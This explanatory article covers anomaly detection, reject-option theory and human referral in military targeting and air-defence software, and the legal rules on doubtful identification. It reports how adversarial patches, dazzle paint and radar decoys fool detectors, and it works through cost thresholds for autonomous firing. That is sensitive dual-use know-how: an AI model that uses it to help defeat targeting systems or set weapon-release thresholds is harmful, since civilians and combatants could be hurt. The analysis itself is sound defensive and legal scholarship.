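# Anomaly detection and human handoff in military perception systems

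## Military perception systems and suspicious inputs

A military perception system consists of sensors and software that finds, classifies and tracks objects in the sensor data. Armed forces use such systems to watch coasts, guard camps and look for targets. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Department of Defense launched in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could review it. Maven's software marks vehicles and equipment in the footage. According to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), analysts moved from scanning everything by eye to supervising what the software finds. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from imagery for the US government.

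Software of this kind learns from labelled example images, and war supplies plenty of things that the examples left out. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, concluded that autonomous military systems will therefore fail in ways that are inevitable and that nobody can anticipate. One partial remedy is an extra component that checks whether an input looks unfamiliar, manipulated or too uncertain to act on, and raises a signal if it does. The signal is a flag and the component that raises it is a detector. (The component that finds objects in an image is a different thing, the object detector.)

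### From sensor to operator

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes the design of a system that is not in service. Its worked example follows one image through the whole processing chain. A submarine raises its mast and takes a 360-degree picture of the sea. An object detector draws a box around each man-made object and cuts out the boxed piece. A separate classifier then scores each piece against every class on its list, in this case the 20 types of vessel with the most pictures in the Jane's Fighting Ships database.

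One of the vessels is a whaling ship, which is not on the list. An ordinary classifier cannot output "none of these", so it spreads its scores over the classes it has. The whaler gets 28% for "training ship", which the paper treats as civilian, and 20% for "patrol boat", which is military. Because the two scores are low and close together, the software shows the officer a warning that misclassifying the ship could harm the submarine or civilians, depending on the mistake. The officer has to click to continue, and the software logs the click. It then shows heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark which parts of the picture raised each score. The military score comes from something on the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid colliding with a fishing vessel.

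That example needs only a single picture. Drone video also needs a tracker, which links the boxes from one frame to the next so that the system counts each truck only once. In *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), some of them from Ukraine's defence ministry, explain why this is hard in combat footage. To save computing power, systems often process only about five frames a second out of 30 or more. The drone moves between these frames, so the boxes around the same vehicle may not overlap at all. A tracker that handles these gaps also helps remove false detections.

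A flag can arise at several points along this chain. In *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017), a detector first examines activity in the neural network's inner layers, and the system classifies the image only if nothing looks anomalous. In the whaler example, the flag comes after classification, from the scores. Sightline Intelligence, which sells video-processing software for drones, uses limits on size and motion, as well as persistence over time, as guardrails, according to the trade outlet Unmanned Systems Technology. The operator may also notice something that every automatic check missed.

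Most of these checks cannot catch a vehicle that the object detector misses. If the object detector never draws a box around the vehicle, no crop of it reaches the later stages, and an anomaly detector that works on crops has nothing to flag. Catching such a miss requires a check on the whole image or a second sensor. In the submarine example, the periscope image and an earlier sonar scan both show three vessels. A fourth vessel on the sonar scan alone would have justified a flag.

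### Three reasons for suspicion

The whaler is an unfamiliar object because its class of ship was missing from the training data. The camera worked, the weather was adequate, and nobody was attempting deception.

A familiar object in changed conditions can cause just as much trouble. *Out of Distribution Detection*, a post from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle recogniser trained in the desert and then used in snowy mountains. The trucks are the same, but the background, the light and perhaps the trucks' outline under a layer of snow have changed. Such a difference between training data and the data met in use is called distribution shift. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, Sightline warns that even new lighting or a different camera can degrade performance.

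The third reason is that somebody has deliberately altered the scene or the signal to make the software misread it. In a civilian study, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested adversarial patches, which are printed or painted patterns computed to make an object detector miss or misread an object. In real aerial footage, a patch on a car's roof reduced the detector's score for the presence of an object to between about a fifth and a third of its normal value. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, so the result is closer to an upper bound on the patch's effect than to what an enemy could count on.

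Older methods of deceiving sensors remain in use. Camouflage hides a real object or changes its appearance so that an observer fails to recognise it. A decoy is a false target or signal that draws attention or fire, or creates doubt. Signal spoofing sends the enemy's receivers a counterfeit signal, such as a false navigation signal or radar echo.

The three reasons for suspicion overlap because unfamiliarity and changed conditions describe how an input differs from the training data, while manipulation describes who caused the difference and why. A statistical test can measure only the difference. DataEval's *Out of distribution data*, the documentation of a toolkit for checking datasets, accordingly sorts odd inputs into corrupted ones and valid objects of a class the model wasn't trained on, and has no category for intent.

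Some Russian trucks in Ukraine are painted in a way that makes them both manipulated and unfamiliar inputs. In June 2026, Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks*, for Radio Free Europe, on military vehicles with vivid stripes resembling the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships. The stripes are meant to defeat the software on Ukrainian drones. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the training images. A detector built to find unfamiliar objects might flag such a truck without any model of the enemy's intentions. Or the object detector might miss the truck altogether, which is presumably what the painters hope for. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* notes that the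 paint is useful mainly where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera.

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Training on more pictures from snowy mountains will fix a problem with snow, but an enemy can respond to retraining by changing tactics. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, made this point about the car tyres that Russia laid on the wings of its bombers, which made it hard for many computer vision models to identify the shape as an aircraft. If retraining takes six months, she said in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), the other side can put something else on the wings the next day.

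A good decoy may give none of the three reasons for suspicion. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, along with its armed Shaheds. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly. Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that the resulting signature is close enough to a Shahed's for defenders to treat the decoy as a threat. For a classifier trained on radar tracks of Shaheds, the echo is familiar, the conditions are ordinary, and no one has tampered with the signal on its way, since the lens really does return that echo. The software reads the radar correctly but wrongly infers from the echo that the drone carries a warhead.

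Bad decoys are less likely to deceive. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that nobody could put up an inflatable F-35 and expect it to be believed, because a decoy now has to imitate the real thing's signature and daily pattern of activity, The War Zone reported. Maurin, whose company makes decoys, adds that a system trained on confirmed fakes will learn to label them. He hypothesizes that even a decoy the software rejects will take up some of the time of analysts or machines.

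### What happens after a flag

A system's fallback is what it does after flagging an input, including while it waits for an answer. It can abstain by withholding a classification or an action, slow down to gain time or a second look, or refer the case to an operator. Miller and colleagues describe all three for civilian machines. Their self-driving car combines them: once its detector finds an attack on the image recognition, the car slows, pulls over, stops and awaits instructions. For a medical scanner, they propose taking a new scan before anyone attempts a diagnosis. Their experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, so the results support the logic of the design more than its performance on a battlefield.

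Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB describe a military example of taking a second look. An airborne sensor detects a group of people moving towards a camp. The software classifies them as people with high confidence, but it gives "playing" and "running" about equal scores, with "digging" a little lower. The officer points a camera at the group and sees that they are children playing. Whether to wait for a better view or act at once depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how much time there is.

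Some products do have a flagging function. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Releases Software Version 3.10.2 Supporting Edge-Based ISR* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Sightline added what it calls out-of-distribution classification to its software for surveillance drones. The company describes it as a second validation layer that filters out objects that do not match the trained model, which the classifier would otherwise force into a known class. In the terms above, the layer abstains. Sightline says this reduces false positives and raises operators' confidence, but the article gives no test figures for these claims.

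Laboratories make more cautious claims than vendors. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, most of them from US Navy and Air Force research centres, describe detecting suspicious inputs as a continuing research topic. A flag or a low confidence score is useful only if somebody knows what to do with it. Pierson finds that American intelligence and defence organisations have "limited doctrine" for handling confidence scores and uncertainty, and says that they therefore fall back on manual review.

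### Error rates and thresholds

In Sightline, a "false positive" occurs when the recognition software reports a target where there is none. A detector makes its own errors, which three figures describe. The detection rate is the share of truly suspicious inputs that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are truly suspicious. Engineers can influence the first two, but the base rate depends on the surroundings and the enemy and can vary widely. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms, whereas a drone over a quiet road may not encounter a decoy for days.

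Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the score becomes a flag. If a detector flags every ship whose highest class score is below 30%, it flags the whaler, at 28%. At a threshold of 25%, the whaler would have passed as a training ship. In an invented example, 10 unfamiliar ships and 100 ordinary ones go by. At 30%, the detector flags six of the unfamiliar ships and two ordinary ones that are far off or half hidden by spray, for a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If four misses are too many, someone can raise the threshold to 50%. The detector then flags nine of the unfamiliar ships but also 12 of the ordinary ones, for rates of 90% and 12%. Moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both takes a better detector, whose scores keep the two groups further apart.

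Researchers often fix the false-alarm rate first and then measure the detection rate. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a civilian study of image classifiers, set its thresholds so that 5% of clean images would be flagged, then counted how many altered images were. The clean images used to set the thresholds have to be different from those used to build the detector, or the true false-alarm rate may exceed 5%. Even then, the 5% figure holds only while ordinary inputs resemble those clean images, which is hard to ensure on a battlefield.

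A hypothetical fleet of 40 surveillance drones shows the scale at which these rates operate. Each drone classifies 30 objects an hour, so the fleet classifies 1,200, counting each object once however many frames it appears in. One object in 1,000 is manipulated. Every drone carries the same detector, which flags 95% of manipulated objects and 2% of ordinary ones. These are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The share of flags that are false depends on how rare manipulated objects are, as well as on the detector's seemingly good rates.

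## When a system should act, abstain or ask an operator

In the whaling-ship example, a designer has to choose the score below which the software flags a ship. One way is to weigh the loss from a wrong answer against the loss from abstaining, which takes time and an operator's attention and may mean a missed opportunity. After assigning a number to each loss, the designer can calculate the threshold.

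### Chow's rule

Chow (1970) set out the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. In its simplest form, a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a rejection (withholding the answer) has a loss of d. If the most likely class has probability p, answering with that class has an expected loss of 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. The system should answer only if this is no more than d, which means p must be at least 1 − d.

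If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the system needs to be 90% sure before it answers. The whaler's top score was 28%, so calling it a training ship would make sense only if a rejection were at least 72% as bad as an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule for two classes as a pair of thresholds. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the system answers "yes" above 80%, answers "no" below 20%, and rejects everything in between. The system doesn't need an exact probability, because an error in the estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across a threshold. For example, 88% and 96% both lead to "yes".

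Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. If a designer slightly lowers the limit on the chance of error that the system accepts, it newly rejects the inputs whose chance of error was right at that limit. The error rate falls by the share of inputs newly rejected times their chance of error. Adding up these small reductions gives the error rate without anyone checking the answers. This would be useful in combat, where operators never learn what many objects were, but it works only if the probabilities are right, and a change of sensor or surroundings can make them wrong.

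*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies by input. Referring a case to an operator has a higher cost when ten other cases are waiting, or when the vehicle in question is about to drive into a wood.

Chow's rule deals with inputs that could be one known thing or another. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection and distinguishes it from novelty rejection, which is for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The whaler was a novelty, so its 28% score was not a real probability that it was a training ship. The rule caught it because the score happened to be low, but an unfamiliar vessel that looked more like a patrol boat might have scored 95% and passed.

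More pictures of whalers would fix that problem, but ambiguity may remain however much data is collected. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that the feature that separates two classes may be missing from the input, or the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the boundary between them. The decoy drones are an example of a missing feature, because they have the same radar echo as a Shahed.

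### Coverage and selective risk

The consequences of a system's decisions are often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine quantifying them for an autopilot that disengages. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008), on automatic target recognition, says that confusing hostile targets with friendly forces may have serious consequences that are difficult to quantify.

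Selective classification avoids the problem by setting a target for the answers themselves. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss across those answers, or the error rate if every error counts as 1. A system that answers 80 out of 100 images and gets four wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. A risk-coverage curve plots the two against each other at every threshold.

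*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. A designer can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize risk. The first would suit a commander whose main worry is wrong identifications, and the second a unit with a fixed number of analysts to review the cases the system doesn't classify.

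Geifman and El-Yaniv built a method for the first approach. It takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled images new to it, sorts the images by confidence, and searches for a threshold, computing at each candidate an upper bound on the true error rate for the images the classifier would answer. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard civilian collection of small photographs, with a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered everything. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence, the system had to abstain on about 21% of the images. For a limit of 2%, it had to abstain on about 15%. Error rates on fresh test images stayed within both limits, at 0.9% and 1.5%.

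The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it no longer applies when a vehicle recogniser moves from desert to snow.

Selective classification needs only a sensible ranking of the inputs, from least to most doubtful. As Rabanser (2025) notes in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, many methods of correcting overconfident scores therefore cannot improve it at a given coverage. They lower the scores but keep their order, so the system still abstains on the same inputs.

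### Learning to defer

Neither approach accounts for who receives the rejected cases. A referral improves the decision only if the operator is more likely to be right than the software. The rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) is to hand over a case when the expert's chance of being right on that input is at least as high as the probability of the software's top class. If the top class has a probability of 70% and operators get 60% of such images right, the software should keep the case. If the figures are 90% and 97%, it should hand the case over. When asking the operator adds a loss, the operator's advantage has to exceed that loss. If the total expected loss from handing over is the same for every case, the rule reduces to Chow's.

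Operators may also know things that the software doesn't, such as the route of a friendly patrol. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) notes that cases which are hard for an algorithm are often easy for a human expert, and vice versa. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, rather than whenever it is ambiguous. The harpoon on the whaler's bow favours the expert in this way, but a vehicle four pixels wide probably doesn't, because the operator sees the same four pixels. When there are several experts, the rule in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) sends the case to the one most likely to be right, unless the software is at least as likely to be right.

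Mozannar and Sontag tested their approach on CIFAR-10 with a simulated annotator, whose answers they drew from real people's labels. The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time. A system that learned to classify and defer together reached 96.3%. It answered about half the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. A second system estimated the software's confidence and the annotator's reliability separately, then compared them. It reached 95.1%, no better than leaving every image to the annotator. Joint training lets the classifier concentrate on the images where the human is weak.

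A rule like this needs records of how operators did on similar cases, but their performance changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system accounts for the time and the expert's recent record. It was tested on photographs with a simulated expert that copied a real annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through the session. Human and software together got 93.7% right, against 90.4% under a rule that ignored time. Tests on chest X-rays and abusive tweets also showed gains, again with simulated experts.

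A system collects evidence about its operator only from the cases it refers, so if it has stopped referring cases to a tired operator, it cannot detect when the operator has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest referring a case occasionally to check.

### Two worked examples

Chow's rule weights all errors equally, but with weapons one kind of error can be far worse than the other. In the hypothetical examples below, P is the probability that the object is a real target, and the operator is assumed to be always right.

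In the first, a drone has found what may be a military lorry. Striking something else costs 100, missing a real target costs 5, and a referral costs 1 plus a 10% chance that the target is gone before the answer arrives. The expected costs are:

- strike: 100 × (1 − P)
- hold fire: 5 × P
- refer: 1 + 0.1 × 5 × P, or 1 + 0.5P

Referring is better than holding fire when 1 + 0.5P is less than 5P, so P must be above 1/4.5, or about 22%. Referring is better than striking when 1 + 0.5P is less than 100 − 100P, so P must be below 99/100.5, or about 98.5%. Between these limits, the drone should ask the operator.

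In the second example, an air-defence battery is tracking what may be an incoming missile. Letting a real missile through costs 100, shooting at something harmless costs 20, and a referral costs 1 plus a 30% chance that the answer comes too late to intercept. The expected costs are now:

- fire: 20 × (1 − P)
- hold fire: 100 × P
- refer: 1 + 0.3 × 100 × P, or 1 + 30P

The same two comparisons give limits of 1/70, or about 1.4%, and 19/50, or 38%.

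| | Strike | Air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of firing wrongly | 100 | 20 |
| Cost of failing to fire | 5 | 100 |
| Hold fire if P is below | 22% | 1.4% |
| Refer if P is between | 22% and 98.5% | 1.4% and 38% |
| Fire if P is above | 98.5% | 38% |
| With no operator to ask, fire if P is above | 95% | 17% |
| Refer if P is between, when the operator errs in 5% of cases | 63% and 98% | 2.5% and 35% |

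Take an object with a P of 50%. For the drone, holding fire costs 2.5, asking costs 1.25 and striking costs 50. For the battery, firing costs 10, asking costs 16 and holding fire costs 50. A rule of "when in doubt, don't shoot" is nearly the best choice in the first case and by far the worst in the second. Holding fire is safe only where a missed target matters less than a wrong shot. (Law and military policy add limits of their own on firing when identification is in doubt.)

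Ralston (1999) made the same point about US air and missile defence in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses. Never declaring an aircraft hostile ensures that nobody shoots down a friend but provides no defence, while always declaring aircraft hostile would mean attacking friends too. Ralston's scheme puts three grades of "unknown" between "friend" and "hostile", and generally only "hostile" leads directly to an attack. Each label has one cost if the aircraft is a friend and another if it is an enemy, and the scheme picks the label with the lowest expected cost. Ralston calls these costs "subjective judgments on the part of command authorities", tied to a time and place, so engineers can do the arithmetic but can't set the costs themselves.

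#### When the operator makes mistakes

If the operator is wrong in 5% of cases, whether or not the object is a target, and nobody can strike an object that has already gone, the range of P for referral in the drone example shrinks from 22–98.5% to about 63–98%. Nearly all the change is at the lower end because most objects referred at low P are not targets, and each gives the operator a chance to approve a wrong strike at a cost of 100. At a P of 50%, the expected cost is about 3.6 for referring and 2.5 for not striking.

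At an error rate of 10%, the lower limit rises to 77%. The limit also depends on the type of error, and falls to about 38% if the operator approves only 1% of the false targets but rejects 10% of the real ones. A 5% error rate barely changes the battery's range, because a wrong shot does less harm there and the chance of a late answer already accounts for most of the loss. All these figures assume that the operator is equally reliable at every value of P, which is optimistic, since the cases that reach an operator may be harder than average.

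#### When operators are scarce

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, ask which cases to refer when reviewers can take only a limited number. They assume accurate probabilities and a perfect reviewer, as do the examples here. If all errors are equally serious, the best cases to review are those with probabilities closest to 50%, where the software is most likely to be wrong.

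That point shifts when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the strike example, a referral reduces expected loss the most at a P of about 95%, where holding fire and striking have the same expected loss. The reduction there is about 3.3, compared with 1.25 at 50%. In the air defence example, a referral helps most at about 17%. A queue that ranks cases by the software's uncertainty, starting with those at 50%, would therefore put the wrong ones first in both examples.

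#### What happens while the system waits

The air-defence figures assume that the battery holds fire until the operator answers. It could instead fire at the last moment if no answer has come. A late answer would then cost 20 when the object is harmless, rather than 100 when it is a missile, and the expected cost of asking would be 1 + 0.3 × 20 × (1 − P), or 7 − 6P. At a P of 50%, that is 4, compared with 16 for asking and holding, and 10 for firing at once. With this option, asking is the best choice up to a P of about 93%, and the better default when no answer comes changes from holding to firing at about 17%.

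So the fallback can matter more than the decision to refer. The expression 7 − 6P also depends on the battery being able to wait until the last moment without losing the shot, and on commanders being willing and allowed to treat silence as consent.

### Comparing the fallbacks

Rabanser lists a more powerful model and further data collection as alternatives to asking an operator. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), a system should call a second model only if the expected fall in the error rate exceeds the penalty assigned to using it. The same logic applies to a second look, a new viewpoint or another sensor, each of which helps only if some possible result would change the decision.

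Suppose the link to the operator is down and P is 50%. An extra sensor reports "target" for 90% of real targets and 10% of false ones, so a positive report raises P to 90% and a negative one lowers it to 10%. The drone needs 95% to strike without an operator, so it holds fire either way and the reading has no value to it. The battery fires after a positive report and holds fire after a negative one, which reduces its expected loss from 10 to 6. The reading is therefore worth taking if the loss it adds, including any from delay, is less than 4.

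Two positive readings in a row would raise the drone's confidence to nearly 99%, but only if the second is independent of the first, and a **second look** with the same camera may not be. A few more frames help when spray, glare or motion blur caused the doubt, because these pass. But a painted pattern stays in place and may fool the software in every frame.

A **new viewpoint** changes more of the evidence. From the side, a roof-mounted patch may be out of sight and a decoy's flatness may be visible. Moving to that viewpoint takes fuel and time, and may bring the aircraft closer to the enemy's guns.

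**Another sensor** can do better still, and Ralston shows how to weigh its evidence. In his made-up figures, 40% of friendly aircraft fail to answer an electronic friend-or-foe query, compared with 90% of hostile ones, so silence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 2.25. If one aircraft in ten is hostile, silence raises the probability from 10% to 20%. An observer reports "hostile" for 50% of hostile aircraft and 10% of friendly ones, so that report multiplies the odds by another five and raises the probability to 56%. If only one aircraft in 100 is hostile, the same two reports raise the probability only to about 10%.

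Multiplying in this way is valid only if the sources' errors are independent. Ralston warns that an identification on a shared data network may be based on an earlier observation by a similar sensor, in which case the system counts the same evidence twice.

**Delay** helps only when better evidence is on its way, for instance because the object is approaching the camera, and the opportunity will last. Waiting risks a loss of 5 for the drone and 100 for the battery. **Aborting** means accepting the full loss from holding fire, 5P or 100P, and also losing the drone if it is a one-way attack drone that cannot return.

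Designers of civilian systems have an easier problem, because a self-driving car that stops is fairly safe, while an air-defense battery facing an incoming missile has no comparably safe fallback.

### Abstaining as a defence against attack

So far, this section has covered doubt that arises by accident. An enemy can also manipulate inputs to cause errors. Abstaining can prevent some of these errors, but it reduces performance under ordinary conditions. Two papers prove versions of this trade-off.

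Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, consider a classifier with two classes, a fixed boundary between them, and a region of inputs on which it abstains. They define the ordinary error as the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on, and the adversarial error as the share of attacked inputs that it gets wrong without abstaining. Enlarging the region always raises the ordinary error and lowers the adversarial error, because the added part contains some unattacked inputs that the classifier used to get right, which now count as errors, and some attacked inputs that it used to get wrong, which no longer count as errors. A classifier that abstains on every input has an adversarial error of zero but is useless because it never classifies anything.

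The result holds for any region the designer chooses, but it depends heavily on the definitions. The classifier mislabels no more ordinary inputs than before, so the rise in ordinary error comes entirely from extra abstentions, which count as errors.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, put numbers on the trade for a classifier that abstains near its boundary. An input's margin is the amount by which somebody would have to alter it before the classifier changed its answer, with a minus sign if the answer is already wrong. Let F(m) be the share of ordinary inputs with a margin below m. If the classifier abstains on every input within a distance g of the boundary, and an attacker can alter an input by at most e, then:

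- the ordinary error is F(g)
- the adversarial error is at most F(e − g)

If g equals e, the second figure is F(0), the error rate of the original classifier when nobody is attacking it. However, the system then abstains on every ordinary input close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push it across. When Laidlaw and Feizi trained the classifier and its region of abstention together, both kinds of error were lower than with the fixed distance in tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

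The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the attacker changes each pixel by at most e. This covers a faint disturbance spread over the whole image. It does not cover a printed patch or a coat of zebra stripes, which can change some pixels by as much as the attacker likes.

Heinzler's (2025) thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studies a system that keeps learning while an enemy inserts inputs of its choosing into the stream. Building on work by Goel and colleagues, it proves limits on the number of wrong answers plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs. Some of these limits hold for any number of injected inputs. But the system is given the correct label after every case, even when it abstains, whereas a drone that passes over a suspicious lorry may never receive that label.

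All three analyses also assign no penalty to abstaining on an enemy's input. Laidlaw and Feizi justify this by pointing to applications where abstaining does less harm than a wrong answer, and the strike example is such a case. But in the air-defence example, a battery that abstains on a disguised missile and holds its fire incurs the full penalty of 100, while the adversarial error counts the same event as a success.

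## What law and military policy require when identification is in doubt

The worked examples weigh the harm of a wrong strike against the harm of missing a target. The law of armed conflict limits how freely militaries can make that trade-off. Its main rules on doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states.

### The treaty rules on doubt

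Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3), on objects, is narrower. It covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

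Article 52(3) applies when a drone has found a delivery lorry and the doubt is whether it carries ammunition. It applies less clearly when the doubt is whether the vehicle is a delivery lorry or an army lorry, because nobody has yet established that the object is normally civilian. Article 57(2)(a)(i) fills most of this gap by requiring anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. That can include a second look or a referral, depending on the time available and the danger.

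Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This standard requires more than doubt. A flag showing that an input is unfamiliar doesn't make it apparent that the target is civilian, so a flag alone probably doesn't oblige anyone to call off an attack under this article. It does reopen the question of whether the target has been adequately verified, and it may create the doubt that Articles 50 and 52 cover. If a missile with no link to an operator raises the flag, the attack stops only if the designers built in a way to stop it.

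Because these rules protect civilians, they don't apply when the only doubt is which of two military objects a target is. A battery that mistakes a Gerbera decoy for a Shahed wastes an interceptor but breaks no rule on doubt. Mistaking a light aircraft for a Shahed raises a legal question, because the aircraft may be civilian. The articles above mainly concern attacks that affect people and objects on land, but for fighting at sea and in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. To apply the law, an operator needs to know whether the object could still be civilian, which an anomaly flag alone doesn't show.

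### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Customary law still binds these states, but they can dispute whether a particular treaty rule has become custom.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. In July 2023, the Pentagon rewrote the passage to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is much closer to the rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, although "indicates" sets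 no level of certainty.

Britain ratified the protocol in 1998 with a statement that the rule in Article 50(1) applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Under this reading, the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops, which matters when holding fire puts them at risk. The statement also implies that the commander gathers and weighs information before deciding whether the remaining doubt is serious enough to rule out an attack. It does not specify when software should refer a case to a human.

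### Whether doubt can be a probability

None of these texts gives the required certainty as a percentage. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general at the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a standard of reasonable belief, under which a person may be attacked only if it is reasonable, given the information available to the attacker, to believe that the person is a combatant. Although a judge can apply that standard after an attack, a designer has to put a number into the software beforehand.

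The best argument for a legal threshold is that the weapon system will have a threshold anyway. If a weapon fires when its classifier reaches 95% confidence, somebody chose that figure, possibly an engineer who never spoke to a lawyer. Testers can check an explicit figure, and a commander can accept or refuse it.

Reasonableness arguably depends on circumstances. Being 90% sure may be enough when a vehicle is shooting at a patrol, but not when a second drone could take a closer look in ten minutes. Cost-based thresholds can vary with the situation in this way, but they treat the presumption of civilian status as one more factor to weigh, and nothing in the wording of Article 50(1) weakens that presumption when the target is valuable.

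Approving a 95% threshold also means accepting errors in advance, which seems different from forgiving one soldier's honest mistake. If a thousand strikes each had exactly a 95% chance of correct identification, 50 would be expected to be wrong. Defenders of a threshold can answer that soldiers also make errors, at a rate nobody has measured.

A more practical problem is that the score may not measure what matters legally. The whaling ship's 28% was not a real probability, and an unfamiliar object can score 95%. Even a well-calibrated score usually describes what something looks like, whereas the law concerns status and use. A man with a rifle may be a farmer, and an army lorry may be carrying the wounded. A rule that below a certain score a weapon may not fire without an operator is therefore easier to defend than a rule that legal doubt ends above that score.

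### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in 2023. Both versions require weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they differ on several points that matter when a target's identity is in doubt.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
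|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | "ensure" that weapons work as required | provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Enemy to prepare for | "adaptive adversaries" | adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Limits on an engagement | time | time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep within them | terminate, or seek operator input before continuing | terminate, or obtain operator input before continuing |
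| If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | it may not select new targets itself | no separate rule |
| Waiver of senior review in urgent need | possible, except for the legal review | possible, with no such exception in the waiver clause |

The duty to terminate or ask is the closest either version comes to a rule on abstaining. It would apply, for example, to a drone that can reach its target only by leaving the area its commander intended. Doubt about the target's identity does not trigger the duty. A commander could change that by making the absence of an anomaly flag one of the operational constraints. The 2023 wording is broad enough to allow this but does not require it.

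Removing the rule on broken links matters less than it might appear from the table. The 2023 text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that started choosing its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode. Unless an exemption applied, three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding.

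If an operator does not respond, what happens next depends on the category of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon will not engage a new target, while an operator-supervised weapon can fire unless the operator stops it. The Department of Defense exempts some supervised weapons from the senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment rather than people as targets. Letting these weapons fire by default roughly matches the air-defence example, in which firing was the better default at any probability above 17%. But the directive sets the default by type of weapon and mission, regardless of how doubtful the individual target is.

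### What the directive leaves open

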